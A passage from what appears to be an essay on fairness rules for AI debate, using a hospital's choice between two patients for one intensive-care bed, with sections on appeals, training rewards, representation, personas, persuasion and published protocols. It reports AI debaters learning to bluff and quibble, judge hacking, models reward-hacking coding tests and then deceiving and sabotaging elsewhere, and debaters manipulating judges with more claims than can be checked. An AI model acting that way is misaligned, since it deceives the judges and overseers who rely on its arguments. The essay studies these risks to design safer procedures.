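An error on this list may not have affected the verdict, and American courts ignore such harmless errors. If the judge is a model, the hospital can check whether a factual error mattered by correcting the facts and rerunning the judge. The effect of a missing consideration is harder to test, because the family and the hospital may disagree about how strongly to state it.

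The family also has to find out what the verdict depended on, and an explanation written by a model may not tell them. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examined models' explanations of why they had denied a request. Three AI judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct, but these ratings were barely better than chance at identifying the explanations whose advice would have changed the decision. When asked whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed, two of the judges separated good advice from bad very well, and the third did so much less reliably. An explanation for the family should therefore say whether changing the facts it names would change the verdict, ideally after someone has rerun the judge with those facts changed.

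An appeal judge could also ask whether the verdict was reasonable, even if she would have reached a different one. Caputo (2026) observes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that American courts reviewing the substance of a government agency's decision often ask whether it was plausible, not whether it was correct. In the dispute over the bed, a reviewer using this standard would overturn a verdict that gave the bed to the patient with better manners, but would accept a verdict based on either survival or arrival time if the judge had the right facts. This gives the losing family less than they want, but it stops the appeal from simply replacing one reasonable verdict with another.

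Caputo proposes "deference to audit" for agencies that use AI. Courts would stop deferring to the agency's expertise and would check whether it had tested its systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. The agency would also keep a file on each system's purpose, tests and versions. In the hospital's case, the reviewer would ask how often the judge's verdicts flip when the order is swapped and whether anyone had checked. The version record would also show whether the hospital can still rerun the same judge with corrected facts, since the developer may have replaced the model.

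### Verdicts that have already trained a model

All these appeals assume that the verdict is still sitting somewhere and that somebody can change it. A verdict that serves as a training reward gets used within minutes or hours. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each reward changes the model like this:

θ′ = θ + η · R · ∇ log π(x | θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that determine what it does), x is the answer it gave, π is the probability of giving that answer, η is a small step size and R is the reward. If the judge wrongly awards a win, R is 1 where it should have been 0, and the model becomes slightly more likely to give answers like x.

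Someone who discovers a wrong verdict a week later could subtract the training step it produced, but that wouldn't undo its effects on later steps. By then the changed model has written thousands of new answers, and verdicts on those answers have changed it further. To remove these effects properly, the developer would have to go back to a copy saved before the wrong verdict and repeat all the training from there.

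One wrong verdict among thousands hardly matters, so nobody would hold appeals to correct a single case. Appeals matter because they lower the overall error rate. If one side is right and the judge errs with probability e, the right side wins with probability 1 − e and the wrong side with probability e, so the average advantage of being right is 1 − 2e. That advantage is 0.40 at an error rate of 30% and 0.55 at 22.6%, the rate after appeals. Random mistakes only weaken the reward for being right, but systematic mistakes reward something else, as when a judge who reliably favours confident debaters rewards confidence across thousands of debates.

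Appeals could still help before the reward takes effect. The developer could hold back a batch of verdicts, send some to a slower and better judge, correct the ones that judge reverses, and only then update the model. If the reversed verdicts share a pattern, such as favoring the longer speech, the developer should fix the first judge before going on. Nobody with a stake in the case takes part in these debates and can object to a verdict, so the developer has to choose which ones to check, either at random or by how divided the judges were.

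Correcting verdicts only after training is a poor substitute for correcting them during training. Kenton and colleagues point out that the theory behind debate guarantees accurate supervision only when the debaters have been trained to convergence on the judge's signal. If no one corrected that signal, the debaters have adapted to the judge's mistakes, and an appeal judge who sees their debates later may share those mistakes.

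Suppose a woman asks the trained model whether her father or another patient should get a hospital bed. The model answers without a debate, so she has no verdict to appeal. The hospital could let her request a debate about the answer, which would be the first hearing of her father's case.

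## Whose concerns are heard?

An appeal lets the losing family speak after the verdict. Leventhal's representativeness rule requires much more because it covers every phase of the process, and the first phase of a debate is writing the question.

As Tyler noted, Leventhal's representativeness rule could mean process control (a say in the argument) or decision control (a say in the verdict). People seem to care more about process control. Tyler cites two of his own studies in which it mattered more than decision control, and one by Allan Lind and colleagues in which only process control mattered. Outside the laboratory, people who feel they have one usually feel they have the other too. An AI debate can include one without the other. For example, a family can suggest arguments to a debater without having a vote, and a model that imitates a disabled patient can have a vote though no disabled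 patient has said anything.

### Who is missing at each phase

A hospital manager would probably write the question for the intensive-care debate. The neutral-sounding question "Which of these two patients should get the last bed?" assumes that only one bed is available. A nurse might know that a patient upstairs could move to an ordinary ward tonight, and one of the families might accept a transfer to another hospital. If nobody asks them, the debate starts without this information.

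Researchers choose the questions in most debate experiments. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues took fact-checked COVID-19 claims from a published collection, had GPT-4o screen them against six criteria, and picked 121 by hand. The sceptics in that experiment judged the claims but didn't choose them.

Letting an affected person write the question causes a different problem, because that person may frame it in their own favor. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) had AI models discuss 1,000 everyday quarrels from a Reddit forum where people describe what they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Only one party to each quarrel wrote the account. If the first patient's daughter wrote the question about the bed, she might ask whether her father should lose his place to someone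 who came three hours later. The hospital could let each family write a version and check whether the verdict depends on which one the judge reads.

Someone also chooses the answers that the debaters defend. Carro and colleagues wrote both statements for each of their 2026 debates, without having experts check them. They also required each debater to stick to one line of reasoning, because otherwise the two might drift towards the same position in different words. That rule makes sense for a claim about supersonic aircraft. But in a debate about which patient should get the bed, two debaters who converge might have found a compromise, such as going by arrival time when the patients' chances are close, and the rule would stop them from proposing it.

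The material that AI debaters argue from usually comes from people with professional access to it. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters a set of sources. A hospital would give its debaters the medical notes, which contain what doctors thought worth recording. The notes may omit that a patient once said she never wanted to be on a ventilator, or that the night shift has too few nurses to staff the bed safely.

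Finally, somebody picks the judge. Carro and colleagues recruited their judges through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and accepted only native English speakers with a 95% approval rate on the site. These requirements are sensible for an experiment, but they don't select for people with any connection to intensive care.

| Phase | A say in the argument | A say in the decision |
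| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the question | families and staff comment on a draft | both families have to accept the wording |
| Fixing the answers | anyone affected can propose an answer | affected people vote on which answers to debate |
| Choosing the material | families and staff add facts to the file | families can insist that the judge sees a fact |
| Judging | the judge reads what the families wrote | affected people sit on the panel |

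### What a two-answer debate shuts out

If a debate allows only the answers "likelier to survive" and "arrived first", nobody can argue for a lottery, which would give both patients the same chance of getting the bed and avoid ranking them. Nobody can argue for a mixed rule either, such as going by survival unless the patients' chances are within ten percentage points of each other. Nor can anyone reject the question and say that the hospital should open another bed.

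Judges who hold these views still have to vote for something. Suppose that 100 possible judges rank three answers like this. (The numbers are made up.)

| Judges | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | survival | lottery | arrival |
| 35 | arrival | lottery | survival |
| 25 | lottery | arrival | survival |

If the hospital offers only survival and arrival, arrival wins 60 to 40. If it adds the lottery and gives each judge one vote, survival wins with 40 votes. If it compares the answers two at a time, the lottery wins, because it beats survival 60 to 40 and arrival 65 to 35. The judges' views are the same each time, so whoever sets the format can determine which answer wins.

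Comparing the answers in pairs seems the best of these, since nobody has to abandon a third view. Three answers need three debates instead of one, and ten would need 45. The results can also form a cycle in which every answer loses to some other answer. Putting three debaters in one debate would need fewer debates, but a debater could then win by attacking its stronger rival and leaving the weaker one's false claims unchallenged.

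Sachdeva and van Nuenen's experiment gives some idea of how often judges would use the extra answers. Their models could answer that the writer was at fault, that the writer was not at fault, that everyone was at fault, that nobody was at fault, or that there was too little information to judge. In its first verdicts, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose one of the first two answers for about 85% of the quarrels. For the other 15% or so, it chose an answer that a yes-or-no debate would have ruled out. The share might be different for easier cases, because Sachdeva and van Nuenen picked the quarrels on which forum members disagreed most.

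One participant can dominate a debate even when it includes more answers. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 3.1% of its discussions with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while the other two models changed theirs in 28% to 41% of discussions. When the models spoke in turn instead of at the same time, GPT-4.1 and Gemini tended to follow whoever had spoken before them.

Letting models decline to answer may also be informative. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer "Unknown/Hard to Say" to questions about court opinions, and the models were less certain on questions where three human readers disagreed with each other. But many of the models' disagreements with the readers seemed to come from reluctance to commit. A hospital that offered this option would need a default, perhaps the lottery, because leaving the bed empty would help neither patient.

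### More than two debaters

In British Parliamentary debating, a format common at university tournaments, two teams argue for the motion and two against. The judges rank all four, so the second team on each side competes against its own allies and has to add something new. A hospital could copy this by giving a second debater on each side credit only for points the first one missed, such as how survival scores affect disabled patients. The judge would hear more concerns but still choose between only two answers.

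Letting extra debaters choose their own answers can have strange effects. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, models a debate among n debaters who name their answers one after another, each seeing the earlier choices. If they all name the same answer, the judge has to accept it. Otherwise they argue, and the judge picks the answer that has gathered the most support. All the debaters contribute about equally, except that one answer is slightly easier to argue, so the judge in effect counts debaters and gives ties to the easier answer. She then credits one of the winning debaters at random. Each debater's payoff is

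U = I + ε · V,

where I is 1 if the judge credits that debater, V is 1 if she picks the correct answer, and ε is a small number that says how much the debater cares about this.

The bed has no correct answer, but the game stays the same if V is 1 whenever survival wins. Suppose that survival is slightly easier to argue and that all the debaters slightly prefer arrival, which makes ε negative. With two debaters, both name survival, because if one named arrival, the other could name survival, force a tie and take all the credit. With three debaters there can be no tie. If the first two split, the third gets the same share of credit either way, so it names arrival, which it prefers. The other two foresee this, so all three name arrival. In any small group, an even number of debaters gives survival and an odd number gives arrival.

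Which patient gets the bed then depends on whether the hospital bought a third debater. Since the debaters all name the same answer, nobody argues for the other patient. This result comes from a theorem about perfectly rational debaters and a judge who never asks why she is being shown particular evidence, so real models may behave differently. A designer can avoid the problem by assigning the same number of debaters to each answer.

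In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies in which several models discuss a question, usually without a separate judge. They note that assigning debaters fixed positions can create conflict that the task doesn't need, and that anyone who picks the panel by hand has to assume in advance which perspectives are relevant. A hospital that includes a debater for disabled patients but none for nurses has already partly decided whose concerns count. In 17.9% of the setups, a model generated the participants' characters to suit the task, so that decision was left to the model.

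### Debaters with a brief from the people affected

Unlike a lawyer, the debater arguing for a patient has no client to supply facts, but the hospital could give it written statements instead. Each family would write a page. Groups with a lasting interest, such as the intensive-care nurses and an organisation for disabled patients, would write theirs in advance, because there is no time to consult them at night. The debater would have to raise every point in the statements or list for the judge the ones it left out.

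Researchers have more often invented the people debaters speak for. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) used six attributes to build 500 personas (short character descriptions in the model's prompt), and had pairs that disagreed about a moral dilemma argue for up to five rounds. Motger and colleagues cite a finding that different personas alone may not make models reason differently. Their review excluded every study in which people joined the debate, so it can't show whether real participants do better.

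One clear advantage of a page from a real family is that it can contain facts no model could invent. The second patient's son might write that his mother rang for an ambulance before the first patient did and waited four hours for it. These facts might not be in the notes, and they would weaken the case for going by arrival time.

The hospital would have to give both families the same chance, since people in van Prooijen's experiment reacted worst to losing their say when someone else kept it. Some families write better than others, so staff should offer help. Future patients can't write anything, so somebody would have to speak for them. Even a good brief gives a family only process control, with no control over the decision. In the disputes Tyler studied, where representation had the largest weight, people were describing both kinds of control.

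### Judges drawn to mirror a population

Affected people can also have a share in the verdict. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this for software that removes toxic comments. Such software usually learns the majority's opinion. Gordon and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how each person who had rated comments would rate a new one. A moderator allots seats on a jury, for example six to women and six to men, and the system draws raters to fill them and combines their predicted votes. It repeats this with many juries to show how much the result depends on which raters are drawn.

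Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries that had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the usual dataset would supply, and these juries changed 14% of the decisions. The system can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision. In the case of the bed, it might show that giving one more seat to a disabled patient would reverse the verdict. A family would learn more from this than from the vote count alone.

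A seat still gives its holder very little control. Suppose one person in five belongs to a group that disagrees with everyone else about the bed. A panel of seven drawn at random has no member of the group 0.8⁷ = 21% of the time, and the group has a majority only 3% of the time. Reserving seats guarantees the group a place on the panel but hardly changes its chance of a majority. If the judges confer, the group's member may also give way, as judges in the minority often did in Carro and colleagues' model panels.

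The method also needs many past ratings from each person. Websites have these for comments, but hospitals don't have them for decisions about intensive-care beds. It is much easier to tell a model to judge as a disabled patient would.

### Do personas speak for the people they name?

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 models with 971 people who had rated tweets, Reddit comments and workplace emails on five-point scales. They scored how closely a model's ratings matched a group's as

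s = 1 − D/4,

where D is the average number of steps by which one would have to move the model's ratings to match the group's. They then added a profile to the prompt, such as "Black" or "woman", and checked whether s rose.

For models trained to follow instructions, such as chat assistants, the profile helped with White people and men but hurt with women, Asian people and especially Black people. The harm was largest for ratings of offensiveness, shown here on a scale from 0 to 1.

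| Group | How its ratings differed from the average | How far the profile moved the model's ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Black raters did find the comments more offensive than average, but the models exaggerated the difference by half. Women's ratings barely differed from the average, yet the models produced a difference. Larger models did no better. Leaving out the profile doesn't make a model neutral, since the models' default ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. The profile did help 10 of 11 models that had not had instruction training, so that training may be the source of the problem. Each text had only about six ratings, and judging offensive comments is different from allocating hospital beds. Still, the results are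 a serious warning about any panel that uses a prompted model in place of a disabled patient.

Rahman and colleagues made a closer comparison in an actual debate. They showed their persona judges the same debates that the human judges had seen. The persona judges agreed with the people they imitated 66.1% of the time. Judges without a persona agreed 67.9% of the time. (After consultancy the persona did help, from 52.2% to 64.7%.)

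Even the 66.1% agreement overstates how well the personas imitate people. The people were right 70.1% of the time and the persona judges up to 78.5%. If their errors were unrelated, they would still agree 0.701 × 0.785 + 0.299 × 0.215 = 61% of the time, just because both were usually right. The same calculation gives 58% for judges without a persona, who therefore beat their baseline by more. A persona that is more accurate than the person judges better but imitates the person less well. A question about the bed has no right answer, so accuracy can't raise agreement there.

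A persona can change the verdict even if it doesn't match real people. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) collected 432,000 decisions from 20 models playing jurors in criminal cases, and found that the ideology in a juror's profile strongly affected how severe the verdict was. Whoever writes the profiles for the hospital's panel would therefore have much power over who gets the bed.

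Even if a developer built a model that judged just as a small group would, it might fail the usual checks. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulates a test that accepts a model judge if its ratings fit in with those of a pool of people. When one group dominated the pool, a model that faithfully followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if it was more consistent than the people, while a model that ignored the smaller group did pass. The developer would need to test the model against the group it is supposed to represent.

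Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that prompting cannot replace recruiting people from the groups concerned. For the bed, a few former patients and relatives could be on call to serve on panels, as some people already are for organ transplants and lifeboats.

### Public input on the principles judges apply

The public can also have a say before any patient arrives. In 2002 Britain's health service adviser, NICE, set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public to advise it on value judgments. In 2003 the council said that NICE should not value health more at some ages than at others, but could consider age where it predicts benefit or risk. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting principles.

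Without such input, the debate reflects whatever values the model already has. In the AI discussions that Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran, GPT-4.1 appealed more to personal autonomy and honesty, while Claude and Gemini appealed more to empathetic dialogue. GPT-4.1 also initially found the writer not at fault in 79% to 85% of the quarrels, compared with 51% to 56% for the other two. A hospital that switches to another company's model might therefore change the values behind its decisions without noticing.

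In the bed example, the public could set the threshold t from the accuracy section, the gain in expected lives that justifies overriding the queue. If a citizens' panel set t at ten points, the debaters would only have to argue about whether the gain exceeds t. Debate handles that question better because it is mostly factual.

This gives people decision control over the rule but not over individual cases. It also lets a majority outvote the people with most at stake, and the Seattle dialysis committee showed that ordinary citizens can choose bad principles. But it is the only remedy here that is easy to use when verdicts serve as training rewards, since those debates may have no real families to consult.

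### Representation that nobody knows about

Suppose the panel included a model of a disabled patient and the families never found out. If representation matters because it makes people feel respected, including the model achieved nothing. The people in Tyler's survey could only report opportunities they knew about. Gordon and colleagues cite research in which juries of platform members made contested decisions seem more legitimate, but those jurors were real people. It is an open question whether a family would feel the same about simulated jurors.

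The objection is only partly right, because representation also changes what the judge knows. The son's fact about the ambulance could correct the verdict even if he never learned that anyone had read it. The moderators' juries changed 14% of decisions, whether or not the commenters knew the juries existed.

Families also need reason to believe that the judge considered their page. If the judge is a model, the hospital can rerun the debate without the page and see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the judge may still have considered the page and found other reasons stronger, so the family should also see how the judge answered their main point. The hospital could publish how often a family's page changed the verdict over 200 cases. Without that figure, it could collect pages that no judge reads to make families feel heard.

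## Is it ethical to assign an AI system a side and let it persuade?

A hospital that asks families to write pages no judge will read is deceiving them, even if the verdict is good. This breaks Leventhal's ethicality rule, which requires a procedure to fit the moral values of the people it concerns. Tyler measures ethicality more narrowly, by politeness and concern for rights. That measure suits a traffic stop, but it fits debate less well because a debater can be polite and still misquote a doctor.

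In AI debate, Leventhal's ethicality rule should cover at least honesty, manipulation, consent and disclosure. Debaters shouldn't say things they have reason to think false, or win by exploiting weaknesses in how the judge thinks. The families should have some say in whether machines argue about them at all, and everyone should know how the debate works.

Assigning sides raises a problem of honesty before the debate starts. The hospital tells one model to argue that the bed should go to the patient who arrived first, whatever the model would answer if asked directly, and that looks a lot like telling it to be insincere.

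### The dispute over debating both sides

In the 1950s, American colleges argued about whether it was ethical to assign student debaters a side. In most tournaments, according to Education Next's *Intellectual Combat*, students don't choose their side, and they argue for and against the motion equally often. This is called switch-side debating.

In *Debating Conviction*, Greene and Hicks trace the dispute to the 1954–55 season, when the national topic was whether the United States should recognise the communist government of China. The organisers kept the topic even though the military academies at West Point and Annapolis and several colleges refused to debate it. Some critics feared that arguing for recognition would make students more open to communist propaganda. At least one debate director avoided that side in case somebody investigated his students as sympathisers.

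Richard Murphy made a more general form of the objection in 1957. He saw debate as a kind of public speaking, and held that a "public statement is a public commitment". He therefore thought that tournaments that required students to argue both sides made them break a moral rule. Defenders replied that a tournament is more like a laboratory, where students try out arguments and nobody assumes that speakers believe what they say. Dennis Day went further in 1966, arguing that students ought to practise arguing against their own views because too much conviction was a greater danger to democracy than too little.

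In their earlier article, *Lost convictions* (2005), Greene and Hicks argued that defenders like Day had shifted students' conviction from the position being argued, such as recognising China, to debate itself. They didn't think this was neutral, because it suited the Cold War picture of America as the country of free speech and taught the detachment by which professionals claim authority. Eric English and others replied in 2007 that arguing both sides protects people against "us versus them" thinking, and that keeping the China topic may have helped to rein in Senator McCarthy.

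A more recent critic, Lawrence Grandpre, objects that debaters treat black suffering as an argument to use when it wins the round, rather than as something real that they have to face. Katyal, in *The Project and Switch Side Debate*, reports that opponents call switch-side debate "modern day sophistry", while supporters say that students argue better for their own beliefs after examining the other side.

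### Which of these arguments apply to a model?

Murphy's objection is much weaker if the judge knows that the hospital assigned the sides. She then has no reason to take a debater's conclusion as its sincere opinion, just as nobody assumes that a defence lawyer thinks her client is innocent. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers at trial to give a personal opinion on the justness of a cause. Debaters could follow the same rule and never write "I am convinced". But the assignment only excuses arguing for a conclusion the debater may not believe, so a debater told to argue for the first patient still must not invent his survival rate.

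Letting models choose their sides wouldn't make them sincere either. Carro and colleagues found that models often picked the answer the judge seemed to favour.

The educational defence mostly fails, because the hospital isn't holding a debate to make the model a better citizen. *Forensics as Scholarship* (Goodnight and Mitchell, 2008) also describes Douglas Ehninger's idea that debate is "person-risking", because speakers expose their own commitments to attack. A model arguing an assigned answer does not take that risk. The remaining defence is the benefit to listeners. Without assigned sides, the first patient may get no advocate, and that seems to me a good enough reason to assign sides.

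Grandpre's complaint also still applies. The second patient's debater will mention the first patient's disability only because it lowers the first patient's chances. The first patient's daughter may object to her father's illness being used as a point in a contest, even if every statement about it is true. There may also be positions that the hospital should never assign to anyone. *Not Up For Debate* (2024) discusses the worry that treating certain moral questions as open may itself be wrong in Ethics Bowl, a debate-style student activity. "A disabled patient's life is worth less" is a plausible example of such a position, even if the other debater could easily refute it. A hospital that bans the argument should publish the ban.

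### Does debate training make models less honest?

Students debate for a few years, among many other things, whereas a model's debate rewards adjust the same parameters it later uses to answer patients. Even in people, debating has some effect beyond the debate itself. A coach writing for Education Next says that students changed their views on many topics through debating.

If the model switches sides, arguing for survival in half its debates and for arrival in the other half, neither position earns more reward just because the model had to argue it more often. But any habit that wins from both sides still earns more reward, whether that habit is finding relevant facts or bluffing.

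As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of whether debate training makes a model more or less honest in its other uses. The closest evidence covers only how models behave during debates, and it is mixed. In the Google DeepMind experiment, adding a critic reduced the solver's judge hacking, but the critic learned to quibble and bluff.

A result from coding gives some reason to worry that habits learned in debate could carry over to other settings. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tests also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage work in unrelated situations. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable there, the models still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour didn't appear. This is a bit like the defenders' laboratory argument, since a model that learns bluffing as part of a game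 with its own rules may be less likely to bluff elsewhere. That is only an analogy, though, and telling debaters that bluffing is fine seems a poor way to protect the judge.

A developer could easily test whether debate training makes a model give more false answers. The developer would ask the model the same few hundred factual questions before and after the training, including some where a false answer would please the person asking, and compare the number of false answers.

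### Argument, manipulation and sheer volume

An argument gives the judge a reason that she can examine and reject. Manipulation exploits a weakness in how she decides, so it works about as well for a bad case as for a good one. One rough test is whether the influence would last after someone explained it to her. "He has a 10% chance without the bed" is still a reason once she knows why the debater said it, but a meaningless technical term loses its force once she knows it was only there to make the debater sound expert. Emotional content can be argument or manipulation, because an accurate account of a patient's pain may be a reason.

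Honesty rules alone won't prevent manipulation. Liu and colleagues told their debaters not to fabricate facts or use outside evidence, but rhetorical devices still influenced verdicts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how persuasive AI has become. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that tried to increase their agreement, then rated it again. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and did an average of eight hours of paid research. The table compares each group with people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

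| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching didn't improve their results by more than chance could explain.

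When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.6). It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The researchers changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. They attribute the drop to the number of checkable claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, that number accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

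Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

These people heard one persuader without an opponent, which is closer to consultancy than to debate. An opponent could point out the false claims, but it would write just as fast, and the judge would have to read both. Multiplying average message length by the number of turns suggests that the unrestricted AI made one claim per 50 words and the restricted one made one per 30. At those rates, a debate with three 200-word speeches per side would contain 24 to 40 claims, about as many as the unrestricted AI used.

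Each of the 30 claims is an openly offered reason, but a judge who can't check them all before the patient deteriorates isn't really weighing them. A debater that relies on this is exploiting a weakness. I think it is manipulation when the debater adds claims because nobody will have time to check them.

Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is some comfort for the judge, who will mostly return to her own opinions, but it does not help the patient, because the hospital needs the verdict within the hour. In a separate experiment where people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI also raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

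### Rules of conduct for debaters

College debate has long had rules about evidence. Keeshan (1979), in *Debate community perceptions of the ethicality of evidence use*, describes the American Forensic Association's code, which banned fabricated and distorted evidence and required debaters to cite the author, date and page so that others could check. The official complaints procedure required a unanimous board vote for any sanction, and nobody had ever used it. A newer rule, then awaiting a members' vote, told judges to give the offending team the loss and the speaker zero points.

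If debaters may use only quoted evidence, software can verify that their quotations are real, as it did in the 2023 experiments on hidden stories, but not that they are fair. In one of Keeshan's examples, a debater takes an article in favour of banning guns, quotes the sentence where the author states the opposing argument in order to refute it, and presents that as the author's view. Showing the judge the surrounding page would help. The rule also can't apply to questions of value, such as whether a queue is binding, because no document settles them.

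The persuasion study supports length limits, but a word limit may lead debaters to pack more claims into each sentence. Limiting each speech to, say, four factual claims, each with its source, addresses the problem more directly, because the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Someone would have to decide what counts as one claim.

**Penalties for proven falsehoods.** Let w be a debater's chance of winning honestly, g the extra chance that a lie gives it if nobody notices, and d the chance that somebody proves the lie. A win is worth 1 point. A liar who is caught loses the debate and also pays a fine of P points. Lying then pays on average (1 − d)(w + g) − dP, and honesty pays w, so lying is a bad bet when

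d > g / (w + g + P).

The table takes g as 0.1 and gives the detection rate that makes lying unprofitable.

| Chance of winning honestly | Caught liar only loses the debate | Caught liar also pays 1 point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 33% | 8% |
| 50% | 17% | 6% |
| 80% | 11% | 5% |

An automatic loss hardly deters a debater that expects to lose anyway, so the fine matters most when a debater's case is weak. But the rule works only on statements that someone can prove false, and a debater trained under it may turn to true but misleading statements like the gun-control quotation.

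Debates also need a rule for accusations. Some judges at the 1977 national tournament warned that a team would lose the debate if it alleged fabrication without proof. That rule would discourage the quibbling that DeepMind's critic learned, but it would also silence an honest debater that can tell something is wrong but can't locate the error. A small penalty for a failed challenge seems better than losing the debate.

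The duty to concede should apply to claims and not to the answer, as in the 2023 experiments. To enforce it, the hospital could have a copy of the model with no assigned side check each disputed claim. If the copy rates the claim false, the debater should have withdrawn it. The check fails if training has taught the copy to keep asserting the claim too. The hospital should also strike withdrawn claims from the transcript before the judge reads it, so that a debater who concedes loses only the claim.

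Presentation needs limits too. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that conducts full college-style policy debates and can deliver its speeches in a synthetic voice with an animated human face. The researchers report that expert coaches preferred its arguments to the alternatives, but this comes from their own evaluation. A sympathetic face gives the judge a reason to trust the debater that has nothing to do with either patient, so a hospital should keep the debate in text.

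### What judges and families should know

Hackenburg's participants had agreed to take part in research, but the researchers never told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. An ethics committee approved this for a paid study of policy opinions, which had good scientific reasons for withholding the information, but a hospital allocating a bed has no such reason.

The judge should know that both debaters are AI systems, that they are arguing assigned sides, that training rewarded them for winning, and which of their claims someone has checked. Knowing this won't make her immune to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. She is still entitled to know what she is reading, and the information may lead her to check a figure she would have accepted from a neutral adviser.

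Before the debate, families need to know that it will happen, who will make the decision, and how to object. Afterwards, they should get the transcript and the judge's reasons. Real consent is harder to get, because nobody consents freely while a parent is dying. If either family could veto the debate, the one that expected to lose would do so. The hospital could publish the procedure in advance, explain it at admission, and let patients ask then for a human committee, before anybody knows who will be competing for a bed.

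If the hospital didn't disclose that the sides were assigned, the remedy depends partly on who didn't know. A judge who didn't know may have read one debater's case as independent advice. Her verdict then rests on a false belief, as it would if she had been given a wrong survival figure, and a properly informed judge should decide again. If only the families didn't know, the verdict may be sound, but they lost the chance to object or add facts. While the bed is still empty, the hospital should cancel the verdict and start again. Once the second patient is in it, removing her would punish someone who may have known no more than the other family did, so I think the verdict has to stand. The hospital should then tell both families and answer to an outside body, because it would have little reason to disclose anything next time if the failure had no consequences.

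Verdicts collected for training are easier to put right. Psychologists who mislead participants are normally expected to explain the deception afterwards and let people withdraw their data. A developer that hadn't told its human judges how the debaters worked could do the same before training the model on their verdicts.

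## Which rules do whole protocols meet, and what happens when rules conflict?

A hospital that uses AI debate has to adopt a whole procedure, and a procedure that does well on ethicality may do badly on appeals. Researchers have published several complete designs, so we can check each against all six of Leventhal's rules.

### Four published designs

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, two debaters, each assigned an answer, write their speeches at the same time, and one judge decides. In the open debate that Kenton and colleagues studied, one debater argues for the answer the model would give if asked directly. In 2026, Carro and colleagues had people judge debates individually, then combined their votes, weighting each by the judge's confidence. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the two debaters have different jobs, and a person judges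 only one small claim at the end.

In the table, "met" means that the design includes a step that does what the rule requires, "partly" means that the step does only some of it, and "failed" means that the design has no such step. "Cannot be told" means that the published method doesn't give enough information to decide.

| Rule | Khan and colleagues: assigned sides, one model as judge | Kenton and colleagues: open debate | Carro and colleagues: human panel, weighted votes | Brown-Cohen and colleagues: prover-estimator debate |
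| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | met: same prompts and word limits, and the judge reads both orders | partly: same limits, but only one answer gets a debater that agrees with it | met: one model argues both answers, and half the transcripts reverse the order | partly: same steps for every question, but unequal roles |
| Bias suppression | partly: controls order and length, but a model picks the speeches likeliest to sway the judge | partly: random order evens out over many cases but not in one | partly: about half the judges start with each belief, but confident ones count for more | cannot be told: the proof assumes that the person judges correctly |
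| Accuracy | partly: software checks quotations but not what debaters infer from them | partly: software checks quotations, but only where there is a text to quote | partly: nobody checks the claims, though surer judges were right more often | partly: right answers win if the argument is stable |
| Correctability | failed: the verdict is final | failed: the verdict is final | failed: judges can outvote a mistake, but nobody reviews the result | failed: nobody reviews the last judgment |
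| Representativeness | failed: researchers chose the questions, answers and judges | failed: no person takes part | partly: people with opposing beliefs vote, but researchers wrote both answers | failed: nobody outside the debate can add a claim |
| Ethicality | partly: the judge can spot invented quotations, but some debaters had orders not to concede | cannot be told: no people took part who could object | partly: judges gave consent, but debaters had to hold a fixed line | cannot be told: a mathematical design, with nobody to ask |

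Someone else could reasonably mark several of these cells differently. Khan and colleagues' design meets the consistency rule partly for practical reasons. They advise researchers to give both debaters the same prompt, because a model that knows it is defending the wrong answer tends to give up, and because in real use nobody may know which answer is wrong. When the debate is over who gets the last intensive-care bed, nobody ever knows.

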